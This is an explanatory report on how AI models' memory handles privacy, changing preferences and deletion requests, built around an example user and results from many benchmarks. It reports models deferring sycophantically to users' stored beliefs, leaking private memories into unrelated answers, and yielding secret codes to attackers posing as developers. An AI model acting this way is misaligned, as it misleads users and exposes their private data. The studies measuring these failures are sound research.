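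Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced the leaks, but it also made the model omit more of what the recipient needed. Leaks rose as the researchers added more facts that didn't belong, while the share of needed facts stayed the same. This is a reason to store less, however well the assistant chooses what to use. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful may also make it volunteer private details from memory, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

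### When nobody else reads the answer

Contextual integrity is most useful when the assistant sends information to someone. In most conversations Ruth is the only reader, and she already knows that she is pregnant. The risk then is that an irrelevant fact makes the answer worse. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of how Gemini uses personal data, calls this "tunnel vision". Gemini might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or recommend only running socks because the user has an upcoming marathon.

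*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two ways a model can use a memory it should have ignored. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life wrongly shapes an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model defers to the user's stored beliefs or identity when the question calls for an objective answer.

The researchers wrote 500 cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories. Two hundred cases test leakage and 200 test sycophancy. The other 100 are controls in which at least one memory should affect the answer, because a model could otherwise score well by ignoring its memory. In the leakage and sycophancy cases, each model answered three times, and another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored from 1 to 5 how badly memory had distorted each answer. A model failed a case if any of its three answers scored 3 or more.

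These are the results for 18 models:

| Failure | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain leakage | 53% | 4% (GPT-5.2) | 91% (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
| Sycophancy | 97.8% | 59% (GPT-5.2) | 100% (three models, including Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Useful memory missed or only partly used | 16.5% | 2% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 59% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

The stored facts caused most of the leakage. Swapping memories at random between cases cut failures to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. Turning memory off also reduced sycophancy substantially.

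A model that uses memory well when it helps may still use it when it shouldn't. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the control cases but all the sycophancy cases. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of cases, but it failed 53% of the control cases, so its low leakage was probably due partly to overlooking stored facts. Claude Opus 4.5 combined low leakage (18%) with the best use of helpful memories, but it still failed 87.5% of the sycophancy cases.

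In many leaks, the question shared a broad theme or a phrase with an unrelated memory. Models also applied the user's characteristics to other people. For example, Ruth might ask how a colleague should prepare for a long flight and receive advice for pregnant travellers.

### How to read the failure rates

The researchers searched for cases that make models fail, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. A model proposed a set of memories and a question, three other models answered, and the judge scored the harm. The search then generated variations on the most harmful cases. The researchers tested the most effective ones on three further models and had people discard any that seemed unnatural. Of 875 leakage candidates, 204 remained. In a check on five models, these cases caused about 15 percentage points more leakage than the full set.

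The failure rates are also higher than the share of bad answers might be, because a case counts as failed if any of its three answers is bad. For a model that failed 53% of the leakage cases, the share of bad answers could be anywhere from about 18%, if it gave one bad answer per failed case, to 53%, if all three were bad. The judge was also strict. When a person scored 52 of the leakage answers, they accepted about a third of those the judge had marked as failures.

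Pulipaka and colleagues think the sycophancy cases are close enough to normal use to approximate the risk in real products. That claim seems too strong, since the same kind of search produced those cases. The benchmark is more reliable for comparing models. Six people ranked eight of the models, and their ranking correlated closely with the automated one.

The study of 38 students by Jain and colleagues better shows how real context affects models, because its conversations weren't chosen to cause problems. As the previous section described, profiles of the students made several models much less likely to tell them they were at fault. But some of this effect had nothing to do with the user, since agreement still rose by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the researchers supplied synthetic conversations instead.

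In a second test, the students rated political explanations that models had written with and without access to the students' conversations. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred them at least roughly for 45% of the students, and GPT-4.1 mini for 71%. A memory entry that recorded someone's politics would presumably remove the need to guess, and so make this mirroring more common.

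### Why similarity is a poor test of relevance

An assistant could show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passed on only the memories whose embedding similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. They also tried having a separate model choose which memories to pass on.

| What the answering model saw | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
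| Every memory | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Memories at least 60% similar to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Memories chosen by another model | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

A 60% threshold prevents the assistant from misusing memories by blocking almost all of them, including the helpful ones. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark on seven models with a 50% threshold. Leakage fell from 56% to 24%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 23% to 71%.

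As the first section explained, a similarity search can miss Ruth's peanut allergy when a question about food doesn't resemble it. It can also rank the wrong entry first. If Ruth asks whether a supplement helps with migraine, the closest match in her file is her belief that it does. A strict filter could therefore discard the record of her allergy, which protects her, and keep the belief, which is likely to mislead the model. This may also be why a separate model reduced leakage but hardly affected sycophancy. Ruth's belief is relevant to her question, so a filter that checks only for relevance would keep it.

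Instructions worked better when they told the model how to treat each memory. Pulipaka and colleagues compared five sets of instructions on five models. Telling a model to personalise every answer, or to ignore memories unless strictly necessary, reduced one kind of failure but increased another. The best balance came from instructions that another model had revised repeatedly after reading failed answers and the judge's reasons for failing them. These instructions told the answering model to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones, and never to treat the user's beliefs or preferences as facts.

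These instructions separate whether an entry is relevant to the request from what the model may do with it, two decisions that a similarity score combines. With Ruth's supplement, the assistant could acknowledge that she has heard good things about it and still report that trials found no effect. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote a set of instructions from the judge's scoring criteria, without seeing any failures. They worked well against leakage but less well against sycophancy. The winning instructions may do worse outside the benchmark, because they were developed using the benchmark's cases and judge.

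Results from *MemSyco-Bench* suggest that the main problem is often how a model uses a memory, rather than whether the system retrieves it. Xiang and colleagues found that in 61% to 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors with three memory systems, the system had retrieved the right memory but the model misused it, for example by recommending the user's favourite laptop over one with better specifications. The general caution that made DeepSeek-V4-Flash worse at using relevant memories raised its accuracy on such conflicts by 32 percentage points when it had the full dialogue. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points.

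The layout of the entries also matters. A plain list doesn't show the model which entries belong together, and models may pay it too much attention. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that they attended to memories more than twice as much as to the user's question. When Hannoon and colleagues grouped the same memories under headings such as health, finance and family, leakage fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points and the models used helpful memories slightly more often, but sycophancy stayed at about 95%. Grouping helped least with entries that belong under more than one heading, as Ruth's pregnancy would, because it affects her health, travel and job.

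### Whether people want the personal answer

Using a relevant memory may not produce an answer that the user likes better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this with 87 people, who compared answers to their own past questions without being told to favour personalisation. One answer in each pair drew on nine entries from the person's profile, and the other used none. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and had no preference in the rest. When the model was told to personalise as much as possible, people preferred the answer without memory by 49.3% to 34.6%. When it was told to use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer, people preferred the one with memory, but by only 43.3% to 40.6%.

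The result depended on the model. People preferred the personalised answers from Claude Opus 5 by 48.1% to 36.5% and from GPT-5.2 by 44.1% to 34.9%, but rejected those from Gemini 3.1 Pro by 59.5% to 30.7%. Google told Fortune (2026) that Gemini uses connected personal data only when it determines they will help. The experiment used the researchers' own instructions rather than Google's product, but it suggests that a model's judgement of what will help can differ from the user's.

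These percentages don't cover ordinary use either, because the researchers picked the 15 of each person's 100 recent questions for which memory changed the answer most. Participants also left out sensitive information, which is where an unwelcome reminder would probably hurt most. The study found that automated judges chose the personalised answer much more often than people did. A company that relied on such judges to tune its assistant could make it bring up users' lives more than they want.

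*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test published in August, has the most recent results on sensitive facts. It simulates people's activity across social media, chatbots and calendars, and some of these people are going through an event such as a miscarriage, a divorce or the loss of a job. In one task, the user makes a request that could prompt the model to mention the event. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77 out of 100 for not mentioning it, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73. GPT-5.5 scored between 58 and 70, depending on how it received the user's history, and Gemini 3.5 Flash between 38 and 60. GPT-5.5 scored lowest when Mem0 selected a few memories for it, so selection didn't improve on reading the full history. On general questions that needed no personal information, all the models scored between 75 and 87.

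Restraint was harder when the assistant could start the conversation itself. In another task, where the right choice was to say nothing about a recent sensitive event, scores ranged from 32 to 64. Google has a sensible rule for such facts. According to Venkatachary, Gemini tries not to make proactive assumptions about a user's health but will discuss health information if the user asks. Under that rule, Ruth could still ask which painkillers are safe during pregnancy, but a request for film recommendations wouldn't produce a list of films about motherhood.

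### Keeping a fact without showing it

Two designs from 2026 make storage and use separate parts of the system. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, describe RD-Forget, which keeps every observation in an archive and builds a temporary selection from it for each question. Leaving a fact out of one answer doesn't delete it, so a later question can bring it back. They state the aim as choosing the selection Z that minimises

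D_q(Z), subject to Σ c(m) ≤ B

D_q(Z) is the expected loss of accuracy when the model answers question q using only Z. Each selected memory m has length c(m), and their total length must not exceed the budget B, which was 2,048 tokens in the experiments.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored much higher when the system received the question before preparing a memory. On questions about a long conversation, it scored 91.9% with the full system and 77.9% when the system had to prepare one general memory in advance. On questions that required linking several facts, the scores were 74% and 56%.

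But the formula counts only accuracy. If mentioning the pregnancy made the letter to Ruth's landlord more persuasive, nothing in the formula would count against including it. To account for contextual integrity, the formula would need a second penalty, for sending information where it doesn't belong.

The other design, SP-Mem from *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, masks private values until the user consents to their use. In a test with 100 invented users, models that saw the full history exposed an exact private value in 16% of answers to requests that needed only preferences. With SP-Mem, the figure was 0.33%. SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, and it recognised between 84% and 92% of the requests that did need private information.

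Masking can't do much for an entry like Ruth's pregnancy, which is sensitive as a whole. For such facts, an assistant could store conditions of use with the entry, based on why the user shared it and who would see the answer. Ruth's file might contain these:

| Entry | Use it for | Ask before | Leave it out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a peanut allergy | Food that Ruth will eat | Telling a host or restaurant | Recipes for other people |
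| Is pregnant | Her questions about her own travel, diet or medicines | Mentioning it to anyone else | Unrelated answers and unprompted messages |
| Believes a supplement cures migraine | Explaining what the evidence shows | Telling her doctor that she may be taking it | Judging whether the supplement works |

The conditions would sometimes be wrong, because neither Ruth nor the assistant can foresee every use. When these conditions don't settle a case, the assistant can leave the fact out and offer to add it. It could draft the letter about the boiler without the pregnancy, then ask whether Ruth wants to mention it. Answering would take her a few seconds, and the landlord wouldn't learn of the pregnancy unless she chose to include it. But even a polite question could be painful if the entry were out of date, for example if Ruth had miscarried since the assistant stored it.

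## How should memory keep up with a person who changes?

The entry about Ruth's pregnancy was true when the assistant stored it, but it will be false within nine months. Few entries go out of date so predictably, but people also move house, change jobs and lose interest in things, and they rarely tell an assistant to correct its notes. Researchers call changes in what a user wants or values "preference drift."

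Changes differ in how much evidence they give the system:

| Change | Example from Ruth's life | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact expires | Her report was due in September | Store an end date with the entry and act on it |
| A fact is replaced | She says she has moved from Leeds to Bristol | Recognise that the new fact and the old one answer the same question |
| A preference fades | She used to ask for satay recipes every week and now hardly ever does | Notice that something has stopped happening |
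| An event implies a change | After the birth she mentions night feeds, but never says she has gone off long dinners out | Work out what the event means for entries on other subjects |

Many systems would miss the last two. Mem0, for example, revises its entries when a new message contains a fact on a similar subject. If Ruth stops asking about satay, no such message arrives. Her message about night feeds doesn't resemble any of the restaurant entries in her file.

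### Expiry dates

The deadline is the easiest case because the end date is in the conversation, but the system has to work it out straight away. In OpenAI's example, a note that a user is planning a birthday party for "next Saturday" becomes misleading a week later unless the system has converted "next Saturday" into a calendar date.

In OpenAI's main example, a user in Singapore asks ChatGPT where to have dinner. Later, back home in California, the user asks for takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests McDonald's delivery in Singapore, where it says it's 5:19 on a Sunday morning. According to OpenAI, the new memory changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends, and ChatGPT goes back to recommending places near home.

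Revising the entry is better than deleting it, since the user may want to go somewhere different next year. But people cancel trips, so if the system knows only that July has passed, it should record "You planned to visit Singapore in July 2026", which is true either way, rather than guess "You went to Singapore". A wrong guess matters more for Ruth. If the system changed "is pregnant" to "has a baby" on her due date and she had miscarried, the assistant might congratulate her. When the date arrives, it should stop assuming that she is pregnant and wait for her to say what happened.

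### Decay with age

Most entries have no end date, so some designs let them fade. Hu and colleagues distinguish forgetting based on an entry's age, on how rarely the system retrieves it, and on a combined score of its importance. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, a framework for selective forgetting, start from a simple exponential formula, which they take from Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human memory:

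Retention(t) = e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since something last reinforced the memory, such as the user mentioning it again, and λ is the decay rate. Retention starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Gu and colleagues tried rates from 0.01 to 0.5 and settled on 0.05 for lasting business knowledge and 0.2 for temporary context.

Suppose an assistant uses the slower of those two rates, measures time in days and drops any entry whose retention falls below 0.05. Retention then halves every 14 days, and the entry disappears after 60. If Ruth went two months without discussing food, the assistant would forget her peanut allergy, which is still just as dangerous. To remember the allergy for a year without a mention, the assistant would need a λ below about 0.008, and it would then keep the September deadline for a year too.

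One remedy is to let each kind of fact fade at its own rate. *Caching for the Future* (2026) takes the idea from western scrub jays, birds that keep track of which of their hidden food will spoil. The paper's system estimates how perishable each memory is and makes the more perishable ones fade faster. It scored 2.7 points higher than Mem0 on a set of questions about events, but did worse than Mem0 on tasks that required consolidating facts.

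Another remedy is to change the decay curve to a Weibull function, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. Its standard form is e^(−(t/η)^κ), which is the ordinary exponential when κ is 1. With a larger κ, the score stays high for a while and then drops steeply. If η is 200 days and κ is 8, an entry scores 0.996 after 100 days and 0.003 after 250, which suits an entry about a pregnancy much better. However, this design measures time from the last successful retrieval, so an outdated entry that the system keeps retrieving would keep a high score.

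Gu and colleagues tested a fuller scoring system, which also considers quality, business value and risk, on 443,902 records from a customer-service assistant run by China Mobile. They allowed it to keep 70% of the data. It removed all 1,000 dangerous records they had added, but it kept 99.99% of the generic, low-quality records and only 70.4% of the important ones. A second sample from 31 provinces gave almost the same result. Deleting 30% of the records at random would have kept about as many of the important ones, though the researchers call the result an intelligent trade-off.

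A system can rank a faded entry lower in retrieval instead of deleting it, and Hu and colleagues note that many systems avoid deletion when storage is cheap. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both retention and deletion reversible where possible. But a low rank could still keep the allergy out of the model's context when it matters. Decay works better as an estimate of whether an entry is still true. If the user mentions neither for months, that estimate should fall for a fondness for satay but barely change for the allergy.

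### Overwriting an entry or recording the change

Suppose the assistant has recorded that Ruth lives in Leeds, and it now concludes that she has moved to Bristol. It could replace the old entry, which would keep her file short and stop Leeds from affecting restaurant searches. But if she only wanted restaurants in Bristol for a friend, replacing the entry would destroy correct information. Even if she did move, overwriting would erase the record that she used to live in Leeds, which she might expect the assistant to know when she asks for help finding a new dentist.

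Zep and one version of Mem0 avoid this by keeping the old fact and marking it as no longer valid. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a system, TransMem, that also stores the change itself:

z = (s⁻, s⁺, r, g, t_valid)

The transition record contains the old state s⁻, the new state s⁺, the type of change r, the reason g, and the time t_valid from which the new state holds. In the paper's example, a user who liked quick solo workouts joins a hiking group and comes to prefer longer, more sociable exercise outdoors. An ordinary search might return both preferences and leave the model to infer how they are related, but the transition record shows which came first and why the preference changed.

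To find such changes, TransMem sorts messages by topic. When a message fits a familiar topic but mentions unfamiliar people, things or constraints, the system sets it aside as a possible change. Once enough of these messages have collected, a language model compares them with the stored facts and writes a transition record for any change it finds. Waiting for several messages prevents the system from overinterpreting a single remark, although it could delay recording an obvious change like a move. When the user asks a question, TransMem retrieves relevant facts and follows links from them to transition records, stopping when the next record isn't relevant enough to the question.

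The paper tested TransMem on PersonaMem, a 2025 benchmark in which users' preferences change over many conversations. Across two Qwen models and two lengths of history, TransMem beat the best rival memory system by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points overall. A version without transition records did worst of the four variants every time, so the records do seem to help. They helped less with the most obvious task, identifying a user's latest preference. With the larger model and a long history, Zep did slightly better than TransMem on this task, at 70.5% to 69.2%. But when the same model had to apply preferences to a new situation, TransMem scored 73.7%, compared with 68.4% for Mem0 and 51.5% for Zep.

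Recording the reason for a change reduces the user's privacy. "Switched to alcohol-free bars after leaving hospital" reveals more than either the old preference or the new one. For a sensitive change, the assistant could keep the new preference and the date but leave out the reason. If the user asks it to delete the old preference, it also has to delete the record of the change.

### Changes that nobody states

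TransMem can record a change only if its language model detects it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect when a life event changes a preference that the user doesn't restate. It uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 invented users, about 163,000 tokens per user. One user, a restaurant owner going through a break-up, likes to be comforted with stories. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. Later she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, and the model has to choose the best of five replies, one of which is the kind of story she used to like.

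In the version from November 2026, the best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than random guessing. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. The difference between changed and unchanged preferences is more informative, and it is small. The models averaged 25.1% on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on those that hadn't. When they chose wrongly on a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, against 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. Every model favored outdated replies, but most of the wrong choices were other replies.

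In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. So the models could use a change when the user stated it, but often failed to infer it. People could usually infer the change. Three annotators who knew the old preference read the user's messages about the event, and a majority of them picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

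Memory systems did not solve this. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0 and 19.3% with the full history. Searching the history for relevant messages lowered the score of every model tested. One search method that matches words found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, while picking messages at random would have found it in 22.1%. A message about a new job or a diagnosis doesn't look like a question about how someone wants to be encouraged. The two newer models also did worse when they answered from their own notes than from the conversations, even though the researchers had told them to write down any preference that changed.

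A 13-week study suggests that an assistant should not revise its entries about a user after every major event. In the study, 160 people described events they were planning and rated six preferences that each event might affect, once beforehand and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that assumed a shift that large after every event would be wrong about five times in six. Smaller shifts were much more common, and the share of events rose to 70% when the threshold was one point.

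Some of this movement probably had nothing to do with the events, because people don't rate things identically every time. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, HorizonBench probably rewards models for assuming change more readily than they should in ordinary life, because 59% of its questions involve a changed preference. When Ruth mentions night feeds, the assistant should become less sure that she wants a long dinner out, but it shouldn't record that she dislikes long dinners.

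### How different memories handle drift

*PersonaMem-v3* tracked how people's interest in particular subjects changed, using more than a million social media reactions such as likes and skips. In 77% of the 1,554 histories it traced, people kept returning to the subject. Interest faded in 13%, emerged in 8% and came in a short burst in 1%. These percentages are weak evidence of how much one person changes in a year, because the data cover only 30 days and each simulated user combines the activity of about ten real people with similar interests, to protect privacy. They do suggest that an assistant would usually be wrong to drop an interest as soon as the user seemed to neglect it.

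The same benchmark tested whether models still relied on a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, after it had expired. GPT-5.5 did so in 25.7% of cases when it used a running profile that it had rewritten itself. With Mem0, it did so in 51.4%, because Mem0 returned facts that matched the subject but were out of date. Three models that searched the original files relied on expired interests in 37% to 40% of cases.

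Rewriting the profile also loses some facts. At the standard size limit, about 83% of the facts that had entered the profile were still there in some form at the end, and doubling the limit raised this to 91%. Some of the lost facts had probably stopped mattering, but one that still matters, such as an allergy, could also be lost.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared similar designs on errands such as ordering food and booking hotels. One design rewrote a summary of the user after each batch of activity, and the other searched the original records by similarity. The 56 invented users changed preferences an average of 48 times each. About 36 of those changes added a preference, and the rest removed or altered an old one. Some changes left no direct trace, as when a user's pregnancy ended and the preferences that came with it disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.4%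 with the summary, 43.0% with the search and 50.3% with the full history.

In one case study, a user had given up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes. The summary recorded the switch, but when she asked for a dessert, the similarity search returned a spicy Sichuan order from four years earlier as its best match. The search also missed her unchanged rule that restaurants be rated at least 4.3, and the agent ordered from one rated 4.0. Over her 20 tasks, the summary scored 18 points higher than the search. Chen and colleagues chose to describe these tasks because the designs behaved differently on them, and the average gap across all users was much smaller.

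On this evidence, a rewritten profile tracks change better than a similarity search, though it sometimes loses facts. An assistant could use the profile for most things and keep facts like the allergy in a separate list, as Zhu and colleagues recommend for compressed memory.

### Whose wishes count, the old ones or the new ones?

Suppose Ruth told her assistant in January that she wanted to cook at home and save for a house. By June she is ordering takeaway four nights a week. She may have changed her mind about the house, or she may just be tired. The assistant could hold her to what she said, follow her recent behaviour, or ask her. More accurate tracking wouldn't settle which of these it should do.

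Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made the best-known case for forgetting in *Delete: The Virtue of Forgetting in the Digital Age* (2009). For most of history, he argued, people forgot by default and remembering took effort, but cheap digital storage reversed this. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. In 2006 a US border guard searched for Feldmar's name, found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and refused him entry. Forgetting gives people room to change, because others come to judge them by who they are now. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people set an expiry date whenever they store information.

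Ruth's file is more private than an article on the web, but the assistant acts on it far more often. If "anxious about money" stays there after she gets a better job, the assistant may keep showing her budget hotels, and she may never learn why. She didn't write that entry and may not know it exists, so she can't be expected to correct it. An inferred entry should lapse unless new evidence supports it. Behaviour that the assistant caused shouldn't count as evidence, and a later section takes up this problem.

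But people also ask friends to hold them to plans they expect to be tempted to abandon. An assistant that Ruth had asked to help her save would be useless to her if it treated every takeaway as a new preference. Recent behaviour can mislead in other ways. Chen and colleagues made about a fifth of their users' activity deliberately uninformative, including orders for other people and brief enthusiasms, because real activity contains plenty of both.

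Ruth's January plan shouldn't automatically take priority either. Li and colleagues point to research on projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In January she may have underestimated how much a baby would change how she wanted to spend her evenings. If she asks the assistant to hold her to an aim, it should therefore keep that aim in her file until a review date she has chosen, and let her drop it at any time without giving a reason.

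Asking the user would avoid some of this guesswork, but current models are poor at recognising when to ask. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a user who can't tolerate much caffeine after midday orders a coffee for a meeting, and the agent needs to find out when the meeting is. Claude models averaged 27.4% on tasks like this, compared with 46.0% on tasks where the agent could work from what it already knew. DeepSeek and GLM models showed similar gaps.

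The wording of the question also matters. If the assistant asks, "Have you given up on the house?", Ruth has to explain herself when she only wanted dinner. It could instead ask, "Do you want something cheap tonight, or doesn't it matter?" Her answer would give the assistant what it needs for the order and leave the savings plan as it was.

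## What does it take to forget something on request?

People also ask assistants to forget things that are still true. Suppose Ruth wants her assistant to forget the pregnancy. By now the fact could be in the chat about train seats, the assistant's replies in that chat, the saved entry, a memory summary based on that chat and the entry, a scan report she uploaded, and a hospital email in a connected account. The company may have more copies in logs and backups. If it trains on users' chats, the fact may also be in its training data and perhaps in a model already trained on that data.

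All of these copies may still exist after an assistant agrees to forget something. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini using facts that a user had asked them to forget or had deleted in one place.

### What each control removes

The table gives the rules for personal accounts in autumn 2026. They come from the companies' memory pages, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

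| What Ruth does | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | It leaves her history at once, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days. A saved memory made from it can remain. | It leaves her history at once, and Anthropic deletes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. Memory entries made from it remain. |
| Deletes the memory entry | ChatGPT stops using the entry, but the chat remains. OpenAI may keep a log of the entry for up to 30 days. | The entry goes, but the chat remains. On paid plans, Claude can still find it by searching past chats. |
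| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less. The source remains. | Anthropic describes no such option. |
| Turns memory off | "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows. Her chats remain. | Pausing keeps every entry. Resetting permanently deletes them all, including project memories. |

So Ruth has to delete the entry and every chat that mentions the pregnancy. ChatGPT doesn't let her remove a single message, so she loses the advice about trains too. If ChatGPT saved her scan report to its file library, she has to delete it there as well. Disconnecting her email stops ChatGPT from reading it, but information from the hospital's message stays in any chats that already used it.

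The 30-day limits have exceptions. OpenAI can keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the details that link the chat to an account. For several months in 2025, a court order in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to preserve chats that consumers had deleted. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its safety systems flag them as violations, and keeps the scores those systems assign for up to seven years.

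Training is harder to undo. If Ruth has let Anthropic train on her chats, Anthropic may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but does not remove it from a training run in progress or a model already trained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces an erasure request through history, summaries, caches and embeddings, and concludes that erasure does not reach the model's parameters. It advises keeping such data out of training, because the only remedy regulators have accepted for a trained model is filtering its output.

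### Copies in summaries

A deleted fact often survives because the system has already copied it into a summary. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers hid random codes that no model could guess, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in 500 chat histories. The system stored each history as the user's original messages, as key facts or as a one-sentence summary of each session.

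They measured three things. Useful recall is the share of ordinary questions about the user that the model answered correctly. Extraction is the share of codes that an attacker could get the model to repeat exactly, whether by asking for the code, asking what the model remembered about the user, or posing as a developer. Residue is the share that the attacker could still get after a deletion. Each cell gives the result for Gemma 3 12B, then for GPT-4o mini:

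| What the system stored | Useful recall | Extraction | Residue after deleting only the original message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 57% / 59% | 73% / 70% | 0% / 0% |
| Key facts | 52% / 54% | 29% / 28% | 21% / 22% |
| One-sentence summaries | 50% / 52% | 27% / 2% | 19% / not reported |

Storing key facts instead of messages cut extraction by about 60% and lowered recall by about five points. But once the system had written those key facts, deleting the original message made almost no difference. Without deletion, the attacker got 21% of the codes from Gemma and 20% from GPT-4o mini, almost exactly the same as after deletion. The paper reports that deleted codes survived in about a fifth of cases, but that is roughly the share that had reached the summaries in the first place, and practically all of those survived.

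Three methods left no residue. The system could rewrite the summary from the cleaned messages, remove the code from both the messages and the summary, or replace it in both with "REDACTED". In each case, it also had to recompute the embeddings.

The deletion test that produced these zeros used only 50 histories and counted only exact copies of a random code, which are easy to find with a text search. The same search could miss Ruth's pregnancy if her summary recorded it as "due in November". Her pregnancy is also more likely than a code to reach the summary. Chen and colleagues found that summarising reduced recall of exact strings but hardly affected recall of ordinary facts, so the 60% cut in extraction probably wouldn't apply to her pregnancy.

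### Finding everything that came from a message

Many memory systems can't handle a spoken request to forget at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most designs for forgetting rely on decay, which leaves the entry retrievable. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), Xie, Wang and colleagues tested six systems with up to three models each on 135 requests in invented dialogues. No combination of system and model fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests. The standard was strict, because the system had to resist every attempt to extract the fact and still answer every question about three unrelated facts.

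With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 forgot what the user had asked it to forget in only 8.5% of test questions. One likely reason is that Mem0 deletes an entry when a new message contradicts it, and "forget my address" doesn't contradict anything. A basic search system stored the request as another message. LangMem forgot more, but it also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address.

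Ohrimenko proposes recording which earlier messages the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. To delete a message m, the system then deletes everything in this set:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that had m in its context

In the paper's example, a user says they live in Paris and later asks other questions. Deleting that message also deletes the assistant's acknowledgement and two later replies from which a reader could work out the city. If the model always sees the previous exchange, as in ordinary chatbots, each reply depends on the one before, so deleting one message deletes the rest of the conversation. Ohrimenko's system therefore shows the model at most five relevant past messages.

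*Forget the Lineage* (2026) applies a similar rule through encryption. The key to each memory depends on the keys of the memories it came from, so destroying one memory's key also makes everything derived from that memory unreadable. An attacker with every file and all the current keys recovered all 35 secrets after ordinary deletion, but none when the keys were linked.

But this method also destroys a lot of harmless memory. If users delete 1% of all messages at random, a summary that draws on n messages has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of being lost, which is 63% for 100 messages. In the paper's test of a typical design, forgetting 1% of messages erased 74.8% of the memories derived from messages.

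Writing a new summary from the other messages would save most of that material, but only if the system still has them. If Ruth has deleted her old chats for privacy, the system would have to edit the existing summary and could easily miss an indirect reference.

### Clues that never state the fact

A system can remove every statement of a fact and everything derived from those statements, and still hold enough to work it out, which is the aggregation problem again. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) places 456 secrets in 15 long conversations. Each secret has about eight supporting messages that reveal it only in combination. In one pattern, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and dinner records name the owner's spouse.

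The researchers first deleted the messages that stated the secrets, along with anything derived from them. With the simplest memory design, the assistant then answered 57% to 60% of questions about the secrets correctly, down from over 90%. But when the researchers gave the same models all the surviving clues, the models worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets across five memory designs.

A model then chose ten more messages to delete from 20 search results. Between 39% and 76% of the secrets could still be recovered, even though deleting five well-chosen messages would have been enough to protect any one of them. The search often missed the right messages because they didn't resemble the request. For example, a dinner booking can help reveal who owns a firm, but it looks nothing like a request to forget the owner.

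These rates are close to a worst case, because the researchers planted clues to every secret and then gave the models exactly the clues they needed. Many real facts have no such clues, but Ruth's questions about train seats, unpasteurised cheese and who could cover her job in the autumn probably point to her pregnancy. An assistant could show her the related entries it finds and let her decide which to delete, since she may want to keep some.

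### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their data "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists these grounds, one of which is that the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other lawful basis for using the data. This ground fits a record of Ruth's pregnancy, because a company would probably need her explicit consent to store it. The company may keep "User prefers short answers" under legitimate interests instead. To have that removed, she would have to object, and the company could try to show that it had overriding reasons to keep it.

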